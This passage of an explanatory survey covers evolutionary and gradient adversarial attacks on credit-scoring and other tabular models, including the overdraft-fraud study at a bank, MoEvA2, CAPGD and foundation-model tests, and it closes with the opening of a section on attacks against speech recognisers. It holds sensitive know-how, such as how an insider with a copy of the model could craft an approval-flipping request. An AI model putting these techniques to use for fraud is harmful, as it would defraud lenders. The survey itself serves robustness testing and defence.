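The attacker could change 16 of the 46 fields. The other 30 included ratings that the bank assigns and totals that build up over time. A confidentiality agreement prevented Ghamizi and colleagues from naming the real fields or rules, so the examples in their paper, such as a debt ratio and a risk grade from 1 to 10, are substitutes of similar complexity.

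### Why the existing attacks failed

Ghamizi and colleagues began with three attacks from earlier research. One, designed by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues for a single decision tree, alters the record so that it follows a different path through the tree and gets a different result. Ghamizi and colleagues applied it to one tree after another until the whole forest changed its decision. The other two attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD) and CW2, need gradients, which a forest lacks, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the forest and attacked this surrogate model instead.

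| Attack | Decisions flipped | Flipped with a valid record | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot's attack, tree by tree | 74.9% | 0% | 10.64 |
| PGD on the surrogate | 17.3% | 0% | 0.10 |
| CW2 on the surrogate | 80.0% | 0% | 0.37 |

A record could be close to a genuine request and still be invalid. PGD changed the records very little, but even a small change to one field alone breaks an exact rule that uses it, such as the formula for a debt ratio. If all 46 fields run from 0 to 1, two records within those ranges can be at most √46, or about 6.78, apart. Many of the records behind the 10.64 figure must therefore have contained values outside the permitted ranges, unless the study measured distance on another scale.

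Papernot's attack still failed when the researchers modified it to follow the rules by leaving immutable fields alone, respecting the bounds and updating dependent fields. It produced valid records for 0.2% of requests and flipped the decision for 25.9%, but never did both for the same request. The researchers also tried an attack that translates the trees and rules into logical formulas for a solver. After 20 hours, it had found no valid example on a public credit dataset with half as many fields and simpler rules.

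In other fields, some examples generated without constraints are still valid. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) reports that up to 82% of PGD's examples broke the rules in data on network intrusions and phishing. In one of these domains, moving the examples back to valid values restored 34% of the model's accuracy. The paper concludes that models in constrained domains are probably less vulnerable to attack than people had thought.

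That conclusion depends on when the attack applies the rules. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran a gradient attack against a neural network on LCLD, the public Lending Club dataset. When they ignored the rules during the attack and discarded invalid records afterwards, an average of 3.7 flipped decisions remained out of roughly 26,800 test records. Recalculating the monthly instalment after every step raised that average to 2,071.0, and also leaving alone the fields that a borrower cannot change raised it to 2,832.3.

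The more restricted attacker did better because fixing the borrower's immutable fields prevented changes that would have broken other rules. The total number of flips was almost the same in the last two tests, at about 2,830. An attack that yields few valid examples after filtering may therefore be inefficient, and its failure is weak evidence that the model is strong.

### Four goals in one number

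The attack that Ghamizi and colleagues built for the bank, CoEvA2 (Constrained Evolutionary Adversarial Attack), takes the rules into account from the start. It ranks each candidate x by a weighted sum of four goals, and a lower fitness is better:

fitness(x) = 2·f₁(x) + 1·f₂(x) + 100·f₃(x) + 1,000·f₄(x).

- f₁ is the model's probability for the correct answer, which is rejection.
- f₂ is the L2 distance from the original request.
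- f₃ is one divided by the overdraft amount, so it falls as the amount rises.
- f₄ is the average penalty for broken rules.

The weights reflect the bank's priorities. The rules come first because an invalid request is useless, and the amount comes next because it determines how much the bank could lose.

Consider three invented candidates with the same requested amount, so the third term is the same for all three and can be left out. In this example, the model rejects a request when the probability is 0.40 or more.

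| Candidate | Probability of rejection | Distance | Average penalty | Sum of the three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.010 | 0.20 + 0.40 + 10.00 = 10.60 |
| B | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.68 + 0.90 + 0 = 1.58 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.40 + 0.05 + 0 = 1.45 |

A fools the model most thoroughly and stays closer to the original than B, but it breaks a rule and scores far worse than B. Even if A's average penalty were only 0.001, B would still score slightly better.

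The formula ranks C above B because C has barely changed, even though the model would still reject C. This weakness arises because the fitness has no term for crossing the 0.40 threshold, so the search can rank a valid request that fails above one that succeeds.

Ghamizi and colleagues call this a multi-objective search, although it adds the goals together. They also tried a version based on NSGA-II and reported only limited improvement. Simonetto and colleagues later developed that version into MoEvA2, and they argue in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense* that attacks built for a single domain, including the one on the bank's model, would need drastic changes to work in other domains.

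### How the requests breed

The attack starts with 40 copies of a rejected request and gives the 16 mutable fields random values. These values stay within each field's bounds and list of categories but may break the rules that connect fields.

In each generation, the attack compares candidates in pairs and keeps the fitter of each pair. This is *binary tournament selection*, and it leaves 20 parents. The parents then produce 20 children by *simulated binary crossover*. The image attack GenAttack copied each pixel from one parent or the other, whereas this method creates new values near those of the parents. For parental values a and b, the two children receive

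½[(1 + β)a + (1 − β)b] and ½[(1 − β)a + (1 + β)b],

where β is a random number that is usually close to 1. If the parents have incomes of 3,000 and 4,000 and β is 0.8, the children have 3,100 and 3,900. If β is 1.2, they have 2,900 and 4,100, slightly outside the parents' range.

Finally, *polynomial mutation* gives each field of each child a 1 in 16 chance of a further random shift, so on average one field per child changes. Most shifts are small compared with the field's range, but a few are large. The attack repeats the cycle for 10,000 generations and returns the valid candidates from the last one.

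The attack uses the forest only to get a probability for each candidate, but it is still grey-box because the attacker must know the 46 fields and the rules that connect them.

### Results on 4,000 rejected requests

The test set contained 19,274 requests that the model had correctly rejected. Ghamizi and colleagues drew 4,000 of them at random and ran the attack once on each. They counted an attack as a full success only if the altered request was valid, was approved and was for more than 1,000 currency units. They then repeated the experiment with parts of the fitness formula removed.

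| Share of requests with an example that is | All four terms | Without distance | Without amount | Rule penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 58.9% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Misclassified | 27.1% | 31.2% | 18.8% | 57.2% |
| Valid and misclassified | 17.2% | 0% | 18.8% | 0% |
| Valid, misclassified and over 1,000 units | 8.45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The full attack succeeded for 8.45% of requests, or about 340, and produced more than 13,000 valid examples. That is nearly 40 examples per successful request, almost the entire final population. Members of a final population usually resemble each other, so the 13,000 examples probably represent only a few hundred weaknesses.

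Without the amount term, the attack flipped 18.8% of decisions with valid records, but none of those requests exceeded 1,000 units. The distance term kept the amount near its original value, so these requests were presumably already small. With the amount term, successful searches reached the bank's maximum overdraft within about 200 generations. The forest's structure may have helped, because once the amount passes the highest threshold in any tree, increasing it further does not change the score.

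More surprisingly, removing the distance term left no valid requests. Ghamizi and colleagues hypothesise that the distance term pulls the population towards the original request, which obeys every rule, and that without it the random starting values can lead the search far away. This fits their finding that a search guided only by the rule penalty made changes with L2 distances from 0.2 to more than 1,000.

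The paper calls that last version "random search", but it is the same genetic algorithm with only the fourth term. Its only task was to satisfy the rules, and it failed every time. It changed the decision for more than half the requests only because it changed the records so much. The failure suggests that this algorithm has trouble meeting exact rules by trial and error. A version that recalculated the dependent fields might not need the distance term. The paper gives the length of this test as 10,000 generations in one place and 1,000 in another, and it includes no comparison with truly random changes.

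### Could a fraudster do this?

Each generation adds 20 new candidates, so a full run on one request needs about 200,000 queries, or 400,000 if the program also rescores the surviving parents. The bank's system handled 400,000 real requests in 30 months. Computing time is less of a problem, since the 4,000 runs took about 24 days on roughly six processor cores, or nearly nine minutes per request.

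An attacker could stop sooner, because successful attacks usually found valid requests of the maximum size within 200 generations, or 4,000 to 8,000 queries. But the attack failed on eleven requests out of twelve, so an attacker who tried requests at random would need roughly 50,000 to 95,000 queries for each success.

An outsider would struggle to make even a few useful queries. A customer learns only whether the bank has approved the payment, but the search needs the probability the model outputs. Most early candidates also contain impossible combinations, such as a debt ratio that does not match the income. An outsider cannot submit these because the bank's software calculates the ratio itself. The valid candidates would have to be real payments from an account with the right history, and every rejection would go to an employee.

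An intruder or dishonest employee with a copy of the model would face fewer obstacles. They could run the search privately, choose the best result and submit it once. They would still have to get that record into the bank's system, by editing its databases or changing the account until the fields matched. Ghamizi and colleagues consider this kind of attacker, a third party who can alter both the requested credit and the customer's profile.

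A bank that tests its own model has the probabilities, fields and rules that the search requires, and its queries take only computing time. The researchers hoped the bank would use the tool this way. SnT, the University of Luxembourg centre where the team worked, describes a plan for the bank to generate adversarial examples automatically and retrain its model on them. The collaboration continued after the 2020 study. According to SnT, Thibault Simonetto worked with the same bank on his doctoral thesis about constrained attacks, which he defended in October 2024.

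For such a tester, the study shows that the model approves some valid requests it should reject, and that a search can find them where older attacks could not. The 8.45% figure is the success rate of one search, with near-complete access, against one model, and does not measure the risk of fraud. A better search might find more weaknesses. The bank checked many of the examples, but outsiders cannot reproduce the result because the bank's data, fields and rules are private. The researchers published their code with Lending Club data as a substitute.

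### What borrowers can change

The danger from an ordinary applicant depends on how much the model relies on fields the applicant controls. Zeng and colleagues assume that a borrower can influence the loan amount, income, purpose and term, but cannot edit a credit bureau's records or the lender's internal ratings. Limiting the attack to fields the borrower can influence did not weaken it on Lending Club data. On a dataset of online card payments, a similar limit cut the number of valid flips from 93.7 to 4.3, because the model relied mostly on fields the buyer could not control.

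*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, by Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), gives an idea of what misstated answers alone could achieve. They allowed changes to income, debt ratio, two measures of credit-card debt, loan purpose and location. They measured the damage by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen good loan above a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Lending Club data, PGD reduced a neural network's AUC from 0.903 to 0.871. On data from Prosper, another American lending platform, PGD reduced it from 0.698 to 0.587, and an attack called DeepFool reduced it to 0.545.

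Under PGD, the share of Lending Club defaults that the network caught fell from 76.5% to 67.8%, so a lender would approve many more bad loans. Real applicants would probably do less well, because these attacks had full access to the model and its gradients. The attacks could also change fields that a real applicant often couldn't falsify, such as credit-card debt, which lenders can often check with a credit bureau.

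Borrowers have more freedom with text, because they can rewrite it without breaking any formula or editing a bank's database. Some lenders let applicants describe the purpose of the loan in their own words. In *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring*, Schwab and Kriebel (2026) found that small, neutral changes to these descriptions could substantially alter a model's output. But finding the right wording still requires access to the model or a good surrogate.

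Companies that manipulate their financial reports may be better placed to fool a model than borrowers or bank customers. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, Raff, Kukla and colleagues (2025) point out that many of the models used to assess companies are public, and that a distressed company may gain millions by hiding its condition. The company can therefore know the model, and it controls much of the input because it writes the report.

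Such attacks are technically possible and there is a motive for them, but that doesn't show that they happen. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021) says fraudsters "might" adopt adversarial examples and notes that staff can inspect risky transactions by hand.

### The same search as an explanation

A lender can also use evolutionary search to explain a decision. Hashemi and Fathi, who worked at the Royal Bank of Canada and its research institute Borealis AI, adapted GenAttack for this purpose in *PermuteAttack* (2020). Their method looks for a *counterfactual explanation*, a similar record that would have received a different decision. An applicant might learn, for example, that a higher income or a guarantor would have led to approval.

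PermuteAttack's softmax selection, elitism and crossover closely follow those of the image attack. It differs mainly in mutation, which replaces a field's value with another person's value for that field from the training data, instead of adding noise, so a housing category always remains a real category. Mutation is more likely to change fields that have recently had more effect on the model's output.

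The fitness of a candidate x̂ is

fitness(x̂) = |f_t(x̂) − f_t(x)| − ρ₀‖x̂ − x‖₀ − ρ₁‖x̂ − x‖₂,

where x is the original record and f_t is the model's probability for the desired decision. The first term rewards a change in that probability. The others subtract a penalty for each altered field and for the overall distance. As printed, the first term would also reward a change in the wrong direction, so the formula presumably omits a sign.

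The weights start at ρ₀ = 0.6 and ρ₁ = 0.2. Changing two fields adds a penalty of at least 1.2, while the probability can change by at most 1, so the search initially strongly favors changing a single field. If the probability stops changing, the method reduces both weights by 4%, and more extensive changes become acceptable.

Hashemi and Fathi tested the method only on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loans with 20 fields, 13 of them categorical. They trained a forest of ten trees on 600 loans and searched for a counterfactual for each of the other 400. The method reversed every decision, changing an average of 2.35 fields. One applicant had a 63% predicted chance of default. Adding a guarantor lowered this to 47% and increasing savings lowered it to 46%, either of which was enough to reverse the decision.

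This attack had an easier task than the one on the bank, so its 100% success rate, compared with 8.45% of requests for the bank, does not make it stronger. The German forest was tiny, and the search could change any field and did not have to satisfy exact formulas. The success rate also included changes from approval to rejection, which would not help a fraudster.

Values taken from real records can still form an unrealistic combination. Hashemi and Fathi trained a second model to distinguish generated records from genuine ones, and it classified only 12% of the generated records as real. They then used Gibbs sampling to draw replacement values from people who were similar in their other fields, which raised the share to 49%. Such records look typical of the data, but they may still violate a formula that a bank enforces.

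The method can also reveal possible discrimination. When Hashemi and Fathi allowed it to change only age, a combined field for sex and marital status, and foreign-worker status, it reversed the decision for 105 of the 400 people, or 26.25%. These reversals give the lender specific cases to investigate, although advice to be older would be useless to an applicant. The reversals do not prove that the model treats a group unfairly overall, because the fields interacted and changes worked in both directions.

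An explanation can suggest a change that makes the loan safer, such as adding a guarantor, but an adversarial example must leave the applicant as risky as before. Hashemi and Fathi include this requirement in their formal definition, but their examples of guarantors and savings do not meet it.

A useful explanation identifies an important field that the applicant can change, while an attacker may prefer fields that staff are unlikely to check. When Hashemi and Fathi excluded the three most important fields, the average number of changes rose from 2.35 to 3.7. Even an explanation given in good faith can help an attacker, because a dishonest applicant can learn from it which answer to falsify.

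## How do newer credit models fare, and is evolutionary search still needed?

Most newer credit models misclassify the great majority of bad loans that an attacker alters. Evolutionary search is still the main way to attack tree-based models directly, because they have no useful gradient. For neural networks, a gradient attack that fixes rule violations as it goes now finds most of the same weaknesses in seconds. The strongest standard test runs the gradient attack first, then uses evolutionary search on the records where it fails.

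### Keeping the goals apart

CoEvA2, the attack on the bank's overdraft model, added its goals into one number, with weights that suited one bank. MoEvA2, the 2021 attack by Simonetto and colleagues, keeps three goals separate and tries to make each as small as possible:

- g₁(x) is the probability that the model gives to the bad outcome, such as default.
- g₂(x) is the distance from the original record.
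- g₃(x) is the total penalty for broken rules.

A candidate succeeds if g₁ is below the model's threshold, g₂ is within the budget ε and g₃ is zero.

Of the three invented candidates in the bank example, A fooled the model but broke a rule slightly, B fooled it with a valid record, and C was valid and close to the original but did not fool it. The weighted sum ranked C first and A far behind. With separate goals, no candidate dominates another, because A has the lowest probability, C has the smallest distance, and B follows the rules better than A and has a lower probability than C. B therefore no longer ranks below C, and A can still become a parent, so a later mutation might repair its small error.

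Separate goals create another problem because an unaltered copy of the original record has zero distance and zero penalty, so nothing can dominate it, even though it is useless to the attacker. Near-copies are also hard to dominate and could crowd out better candidates. MoEvA2 addresses this with the selection algorithm R-NSGA-III, a descendant of NSGA-II. The algorithm sets out *reference directions*, each representing one balance between the goals. It assigns every candidate to the nearest direction and fills the last places from directions with few survivors. The "R" version concentrates the directions around the balances the user prefers.

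MoEvA2 also starts with exact copies of the original record, whereas CoEvA2 gave the mutable fields random values, which broke many rules at the outset. The copies satisfy every rule, so later generations only have to keep satisfying them. Simonetto and colleagues found in preliminary tests that starting with copies worked better than starting with random values. Crossing identical records changes nothing, so all the early variety has to come from mutation.

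The third change is *two-point crossover*, which cuts the list of fields in two places and swaps the block between the cuts. Suppose two valid candidates are applications for 36-month loans at 1% a month. One is for 10,000 dollars with an instalment of 332.14 dollars, and the other is for 9,000 dollars with an instalment of 298.93 dollars. CoEvA2's crossover calculates a new value for each field separately. If β is 0.8 for the amount and 1.2 for the instalment, one child has an amount of 9,900 dollars and an instalment of 335.46 dollars. The correct instalment is 328.82 dollars, so the child is invalid. Two-point crossover copies values unchanged, so the amount and instalment still match if they come from the same parent. A cut can separate them, so the method reduces the risk of invalid children but doesn't remove it.

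Mutation changes only mutable fields and keeps each one within its bounds, so the penalty mainly handles relations between fields. The paper's main text describes choosing parents by tournament, but its appendix describes a random draw.

### Loans, botnets, malware and phishing

For the LCLD test, Simonetto and colleagues trained a neural network and a forest of 125 trees to predict which loans would default. Both had an AUC of 0.72. They then used an L2 budget of 0.2 to attack 4,000 loans that the model had correctly flagged as likely to default.

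They compared MoEvA2 with plain PGD and with their own constrained version, C-PGD. At each step, C-PGD tries to increase

loss(x) − Σ penalty(x, ω),

where the loss measures how wrong the model is and the sum covers the rules ω. It can follow the gradient only for rules whose penalty is convex, or bowl-shaped. It handles the others by repairing the record after each step.

The other three datasets cover botnet traffic (from networks of hijacked computers), malicious programs and phishing addresses. Their rules have the same form as the loan rules. For example, a packet cannot exceed 1,500 bytes, and a hostname cannot be longer than the web address that contains it. The table gives percentages of attacked records.

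| Data and model | Attack | Valid | Misclassified | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, neural network | PGD | 0 | 22.2 | 0 |
| | C-PGD | 61.7 | 22.0 | 9.85 |
| | MoEvA2 | 100 | 99.9 | 97.48 |
| LCLD, random forest | Papernot's attack | 0 | 11.9 | 0 |
| | MoEvA2 | 99.98 | 61.8 | 41.51 |
| Botnet, neural network | PGD | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| | C-PGD | 0 | 17.6 | 0 |
| | MoEvA2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
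| Botnet, random forest | MoEvA2 | 100 | 7.6 | 5.41 |
| Malware, random forest | MoEvA2 | 100 | 100 | 39.3 |
| Phishing, random forest | Papernot's attack | 84.2 | 11.3 | 8.5 |
| | MoEvA2 | 100 | 32.1 | 31.9 |

The last column is the success rate. It can be much lower than the other two because one candidate may be valid while a different one fools the model.

MoEvA2 did far worse against the forests, for reasons that differed by dataset. On the botnet forest, it rarely changed the model's answer, even when the altered records did not have to be valid. This may be because the forest's score is flat around most records, but the study did not test that. On the malware forest, the search could fool the model and could satisfy the validity rules for every program, but it did both at once for only 39.3%.

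These figures do not show how much better MoEvA2 is than CoEvA2, because Simonetto and colleagues did not run the two on the same model. The bank's attack also had no fixed distance limit, and its success rate counted only large requests.

MoEvA2 fooled the LCLD network on about 84% of records after 12 generations and 95.45% after 50. Doubling the budget from 100 to 200 generations added only one percentage point. The botnet network needed a longer search, with success on 12.92% of records after 100 generations, 99.48% after 500 and 100% after 1,000. A botnet record has 432 mutable fields, compared with 28 for a loan. After 100 generations, the botnet model's probability was falling, but too slowly to reach the threshold.

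### Gradients catch up

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues asked whether gradient attacks were unsuited to this kind of data or C-PGD was a poor gradient attack. They designed a new gradient attack, Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD), which made four changes to C-PGD.

C-PGD shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule. CAPGD starts with a step of twice the distance budget and checks its progress at intervals. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have improved the objective, or if the best result has not improved since the last check and the step has stayed the same size. It also uses *momentum*, which carries over part of the previous movement. If z is the point that the gradient suggests from the current record x_k, the next record is

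x_{k+1} = repair(project(x_k + 0.75(z − x_k) + 0.25(x_k − x_{k−1}))).

The "project" step brings the record back within the distance budget, and the "repair" step recalculates fields that a formula determines, such as the instalment. The attack runs twice, once from the original record and once from a random point nearby, in case the first run gets stuck among invalid records.

Simonetto and colleagues tested CAPGD on five types of neural network that performed about as well as XGBoost, a widely used tree-based method. Two of them, TabTransformer and TabNet, use attention, the mechanism behind language models. RLN learns how strongly to restrain each of its weights, STG learns which fields to ignore, and VIME is first trained to fill in missing values. They also built the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), which runs CAPGD and then uses MoEvA2 on the records on which CAPGD failed.

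The LCLD results below give the percentage of defaulted loans that each network still classifies correctly under attack (its robust accuracy on those loans). The distance budget was 0.5.

| Network | No attack | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA | Seconds: CAPGD / MoEvA2 / CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 5 / 124 / 83 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1 / 50 / 10 |
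| VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 1 / 49 / 13 |
| STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 3 / 60 / 57 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4 / 68 / 23 |

Evolutionary search (MoEvA2) did much better than the gradient attack (CAPGD) against TabTransformer but much worse against VIME. Adding the search to CAPGD lowered robust accuracy by 19.2 percentage points for TabTransformer and 5.9 for TabNet, but by less than two points for the other three networks. On a hospital dataset, CAPGD alone beat MoEvA2 against all five networks.

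Across all four datasets and five networks, CAPGD succeeded on 477 records where the other attacks failed, and MoEvA2 succeeded on 953 such records. A third attack, BF*, which searches through a graph of possible changes, added only five. Combining CAPGD and MoEvA2 therefore finds weaknesses that either would miss alone, and it saves time because the slower MoEvA2 handles only the difficult records. MoEvA2 creates 100 new candidates in each of 100 generations, so it needs about 10,000 queries per record, a twentieth of CoEvA2's total.

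Repairing the record at every step was essential on LCLD, as Zeng and colleagues also found. Without it, VIME's robust accuracy under CAPGD was 17.9% instead of 2.6%, and TabNet's was 30.4% instead of 6.3%. The repairs made almost no difference on the hospital and phishing data, probably because LCLD has exact formulas that small changes easily break.

The comparison exaggerates CAPGD's advance over C-PGD, which had no effect on any of the five LCLD networks. Each gradient attack had ten steps, which means C-PGD's published schedule makes each step a tenth the length of the last. If the steps follow this schedule exactly, they add up to about 11% of the distance budget. In the 2021 experiment, C-PGD had 1,000 steps and could move much farther. It still succeeded on only 9.85% of LCLD records, so CAPGD is probably the better attack.

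STG appears to be much harder to fool than the others. Raising the search from 100 to 1,000 generations left its robust accuracy at 53.6%. Ignoring some fields may help STG, but the study did not test this. CAA became less effective when the researchers raised the distance budget from 1 to 5. Robust accuracy rose from 38.5% to 48.9% for STG and from 2.2% to 7.1% for TabTransformer. The larger budget cannot make a model safer, because any record within a distance of 1 is also within a distance of 5, so the attack must have missed examples that it could find in the smaller space.

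### Where gradients still fail

On the botnet data, CAPGD did not lower the accuracy of any of the five networks, which remained between 95.1% and 97.8%. Raising the number of gradient steps to 100 did not help CAA either. A longer evolutionary search broke two more networks completely, as these robust accuracies under CAA show:

| Network | 100 generations | 200 generations | 1,000 generations |
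|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 40.8% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| RLN | 94.0% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

After 100 generations, RLN looked almost as robust as STG. A tester who stopped there would have badly overestimated RLN's robustness, and stopping at 1,000 generations could lead to the same mistake with STG and TabTransformer.

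The 2021 paper by Simonetto and colleagues attributes the failure of gradients to the number of rules. The botnet data has 360 relations between fields. Each adds a penalty, and the penalties' gradients can conflict. Suppose field a must be at least b and at most c, but a is 0.5, b is 0.6 and c is 0.4. The first rule's penalty pushes a up and the second's pushes it down by the same amount, so a does not move. Lowering b and raising c would repair the record, but fooling the model may require a high b. With hundreds of such conflicts, following the combined gradient need not lead to a valid record.

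MoEvA2 starts from a valid record, tries changes and can keep valid candidates while it explores others, so it does not need a single direction of change that suits every rule. This explanation fits the results, but neither study tested it by varying the number of rules.

### Tree ensembles and foundation models

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, extended these tests to tree ensembles and a newer type of model. They used datasets and trained models from TabularBench, a benchmark by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy that relies on CAA. BGL BNP Paribas, the bank in the overdraft study, helped fund the work.

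A *tabular foundation model* learns in advance from many artificial tables. The user then supplies labelled records as context, and the model classifies new ones without further training. The study tested two, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with up to 10,000 records as context. It also tested a random forest and XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. CAPGD does not work on trees, so CAA uses only evolutionary search against these two tree-based models.

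The attacks enforced the relations between fields, and the LCLD results again give the percentage of bad loans caught:

| Model | No attack | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6 | Not applicable | 27.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 | Not applicable | 10.3 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 22.4 | 9.0 |
| TabICL | 59.6 | 18.5 | 10.2 |
| STG | 66.0 | 56.1 | 52.6 |

The foundation models caught fewer bad loans even before the attack, and CAA made them miss more than four fifths of those they did catch. The evolutionary stage mattered for both models, and it mattered even more on the phishing data. There, TabICL's robust accuracy was 82.9% under CAPGD, which uses only gradients, but 20.2% under CAA, so a gradient-only test would have made the model look robust.

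The random forest may be less robust than its second place in the table suggests. In another experiment from the same study, Djilani and colleagues tested the other models on the altered loans that CAA had produced for VIME. The forest caught only 6.5% of these bad loans, compared with 27.5% when the search attacked it directly. Most of its apparent robustness on LCLD therefore came from the weakness of the direct search. XGBoost did about equally badly in both cases, catching 10.2% of the transferred loans and 10.3% under direct attack.

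Evolutionary search is therefore not always the best attack on a forest. An attacker with suitable training data could train a neural network as a surrogate, attack it mainly with gradients and use the results on the forest, without querying the forest during the search. How well this works depends on the data. On phishing addresses, the most effective surrogate left the forest with a robust accuracy of 76.3%, while direct search reduced it to 48.3%. The surrogate attacks on the bank's model might also have done better if they had followed its rules.

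The attacker's data also matters when the surrogate is another copy of the same foundation model. TabPFNv2's robust accuracy on LCLD was 9.2% when the attacker had the lender's exact context, 32.6% on average with 10,000 other records from the same source, and 46.0% with only a tenth of the lender's context. An outsider with similar loan data could therefore do considerable damage, but much less than an insider with the full context. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points for the 10,000 other records.

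### High success rates and weak rules

An attack that needs only the model's final decision would be more realistic for an outsider. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that alters a single candidate record instead of evolving a population. It ranks fields by their SHAP values, which estimate how much each field contributed to a prediction, and changes influential fields until the decision flips. It then repeatedly halves the gap between the last record that failed and the first that succeeded. Finally, it moves fields back towards their original values while the decision stays flipped.

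On the credit card approval dataset, one of five, the attack's reported success rates range from 95.73% against a decision tree to 100% against RoBERTa, a language model. They include 95.84% against XGBoost, 95.92% against a random forest and 96.84% against TabPFN. The RoBERTa figure means little, because without fine-tuning the model classified only 53.27% of records correctly before the attack.

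The tasks are not comparable with the one in which MoEvA2 scored a much lower 41.51% against the LCLD forest. Kazoom and colleagues say their attack respects ranges, data types and business rules, but they name no relation between fields, such as a debt ratio or an instalment formula, and give no distance limit alongside the results. Simonetto and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that an attack allowed to change a record enough can always succeed, because it can turn the record into a genuine one from the other class. For example, it could replace a poor applicant's details with a rich applicant's.

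The claim that the attack needs few queries is also hard to check, because the results give the number of iterations, and one iteration may take several queries. On the credit data, the attack averaged ten iterations, the maximum allowed, against every model except the untuned RoBERTa. Calculating SHAP values usually takes many further evaluations of the model.

AURORA, the evaluation tool by Silva and colleagues, does not check relations between fields either, but it shows how much accounting for validity can change such figures. They demonstrated it in 2026 on network traffic, not credit data, with a tree-based CatBoost model that used four fields. None of the attacks was evolutionary. HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack designed for images, changed the model's answer for 81.8% of records, partly by writing numbers as high as 247,739 into fields that can hold only 0 or 1. AURORA's adjustment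 for distance and validity cut the figure to 0.12%. When the researchers rounded the attack's output to permitted values, it still changed 42.9% of answers. A2PM, an attack that keeps to limits set for each field, changed 89.2% of answers.

AURORA combines its measurements into a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more robust models. In the worst case, CatBoost scored 13 against attacks that respected the limits on each field and 73 against those that did not. Even the 73 depends partly on invalid records, because AURORA does not adjust for them in one of the score's three measures, the loss of accuracy.

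## How does a genetic algorithm make a speech recogniser hear something else?

A genetic algorithm adds faint noise to copies of a recording and combines the copies that bring the recogniser closest to a wrong answer into new ones. When the recogniser chooses from ten words, the search can usually make it choose any of the nine wrong ones. The search can also easily garble the transcript of a recogniser that writes out sentences, but it usually fails to produce the exact words the attacker wants.

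The experiments behind these findings date from 2018 to 2020, and newer recognisers have replaced the ones they attacked. Attacks using sentences usually targeted *Project DeepSpeech*, Mozilla's open-source recogniser. Mozilla has since discontinued it and archived its code in June 2025. Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Example Attacks against ASR Systems*, already described a different design, the Conformer, as the most popular and advanced.

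### Ten spoken commands

Alzantot and colleagues published the first of these attacks in 2018. They attacked a small convolutional network that recognises ten spoken commands and gets about 90% of clips right.

The attack makes copies of a clip and adds noise to the lowest bits of some samples, so that no sample changes by more than 255. A copy's fitness depends on the network's score for the target word. Softmax selection, crossover and rare mutations then work much as in GenAttack, the image attack. Unlike GenAttack, the published algorithm has no elitism. Children replace the whole population, so the best candidate can disappear between generations.

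The researchers took 50 clips of each of the ten words and tried to turn every clip into each of the other nine words, for 4,500 attempts in total. They limited each attempt to 500 generations. The attack produced the target word in 87% of attempts, with a median time of 37 seconds on one graphics card. It always succeeded when any wrong word was acceptable. The paper does not give the population size, so the number of queries is unclear.

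Alzantot and colleagues tested the altered clips on listeners, though later accounts disagree about whether anyone did. Twenty-three people labelled 1,500 successful adversarial clips without knowing the original or target words. They chose the original word for 89% of the clips, the target word for 0.6% and another word for 9.4%. The paper at one point calls the 89% a share of participants, but no whole number of people out of 23 gives that percentage, so it must be a share of the labels.

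The test shows that people usually still understood the word, but not whether they noticed the noise. It also included no unaltered clips for comparison. Volunteers had recorded those clips themselves, and listeners may have misheard some of them too.

*SirenAttack* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2019) attacked a network of the same design with *particle swarm optimisation*, a relative of the genetic algorithm. Its candidates move through the space of possible noises instead of breeding, and each is drawn towards the best position it has found and the best that any candidate has found. This attack produced the target word in 95.25% of attempts. However, it appears to have allowed changes of up to 800 per sample, about three times the limit in the genetic attack, so the result does not show that a swarm searches better.

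The difficulty also depended on the pair of words. Turning "yes" into "stop" could take 10 iterations, while turning "stop" into "yes" took 160. Each run of the swarm used 25 candidates and 30 iterations, and a single attempt could take up to 300 runs, or 225,000 queries.

### Why a sentence is harder

DeepSpeech can output any text, at up to 50 characters per second of audio, so the attacker can no longer choose one of ten scores and raise it.

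Suppose the attacker wants the transcript "open the front door" and sees only the transcript the recogniser returns. If the fitness is the number of correct words, it has five possible values, from 0 to 4. Nearly all early candidates score 0, so selection has no basis for preferring one over another. When one candidate finally produces "door", its score rises only to 1, and the search has to preserve that word until another appears.

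Counting correct letters gives finer steps in the score, but many candidates still produce identical text and so score the same. *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition* (2022) attributes the difficulty of transcript-only attacks to this discrete output and the huge number of audio samples an attacker could alter.

### A loss that measures near misses

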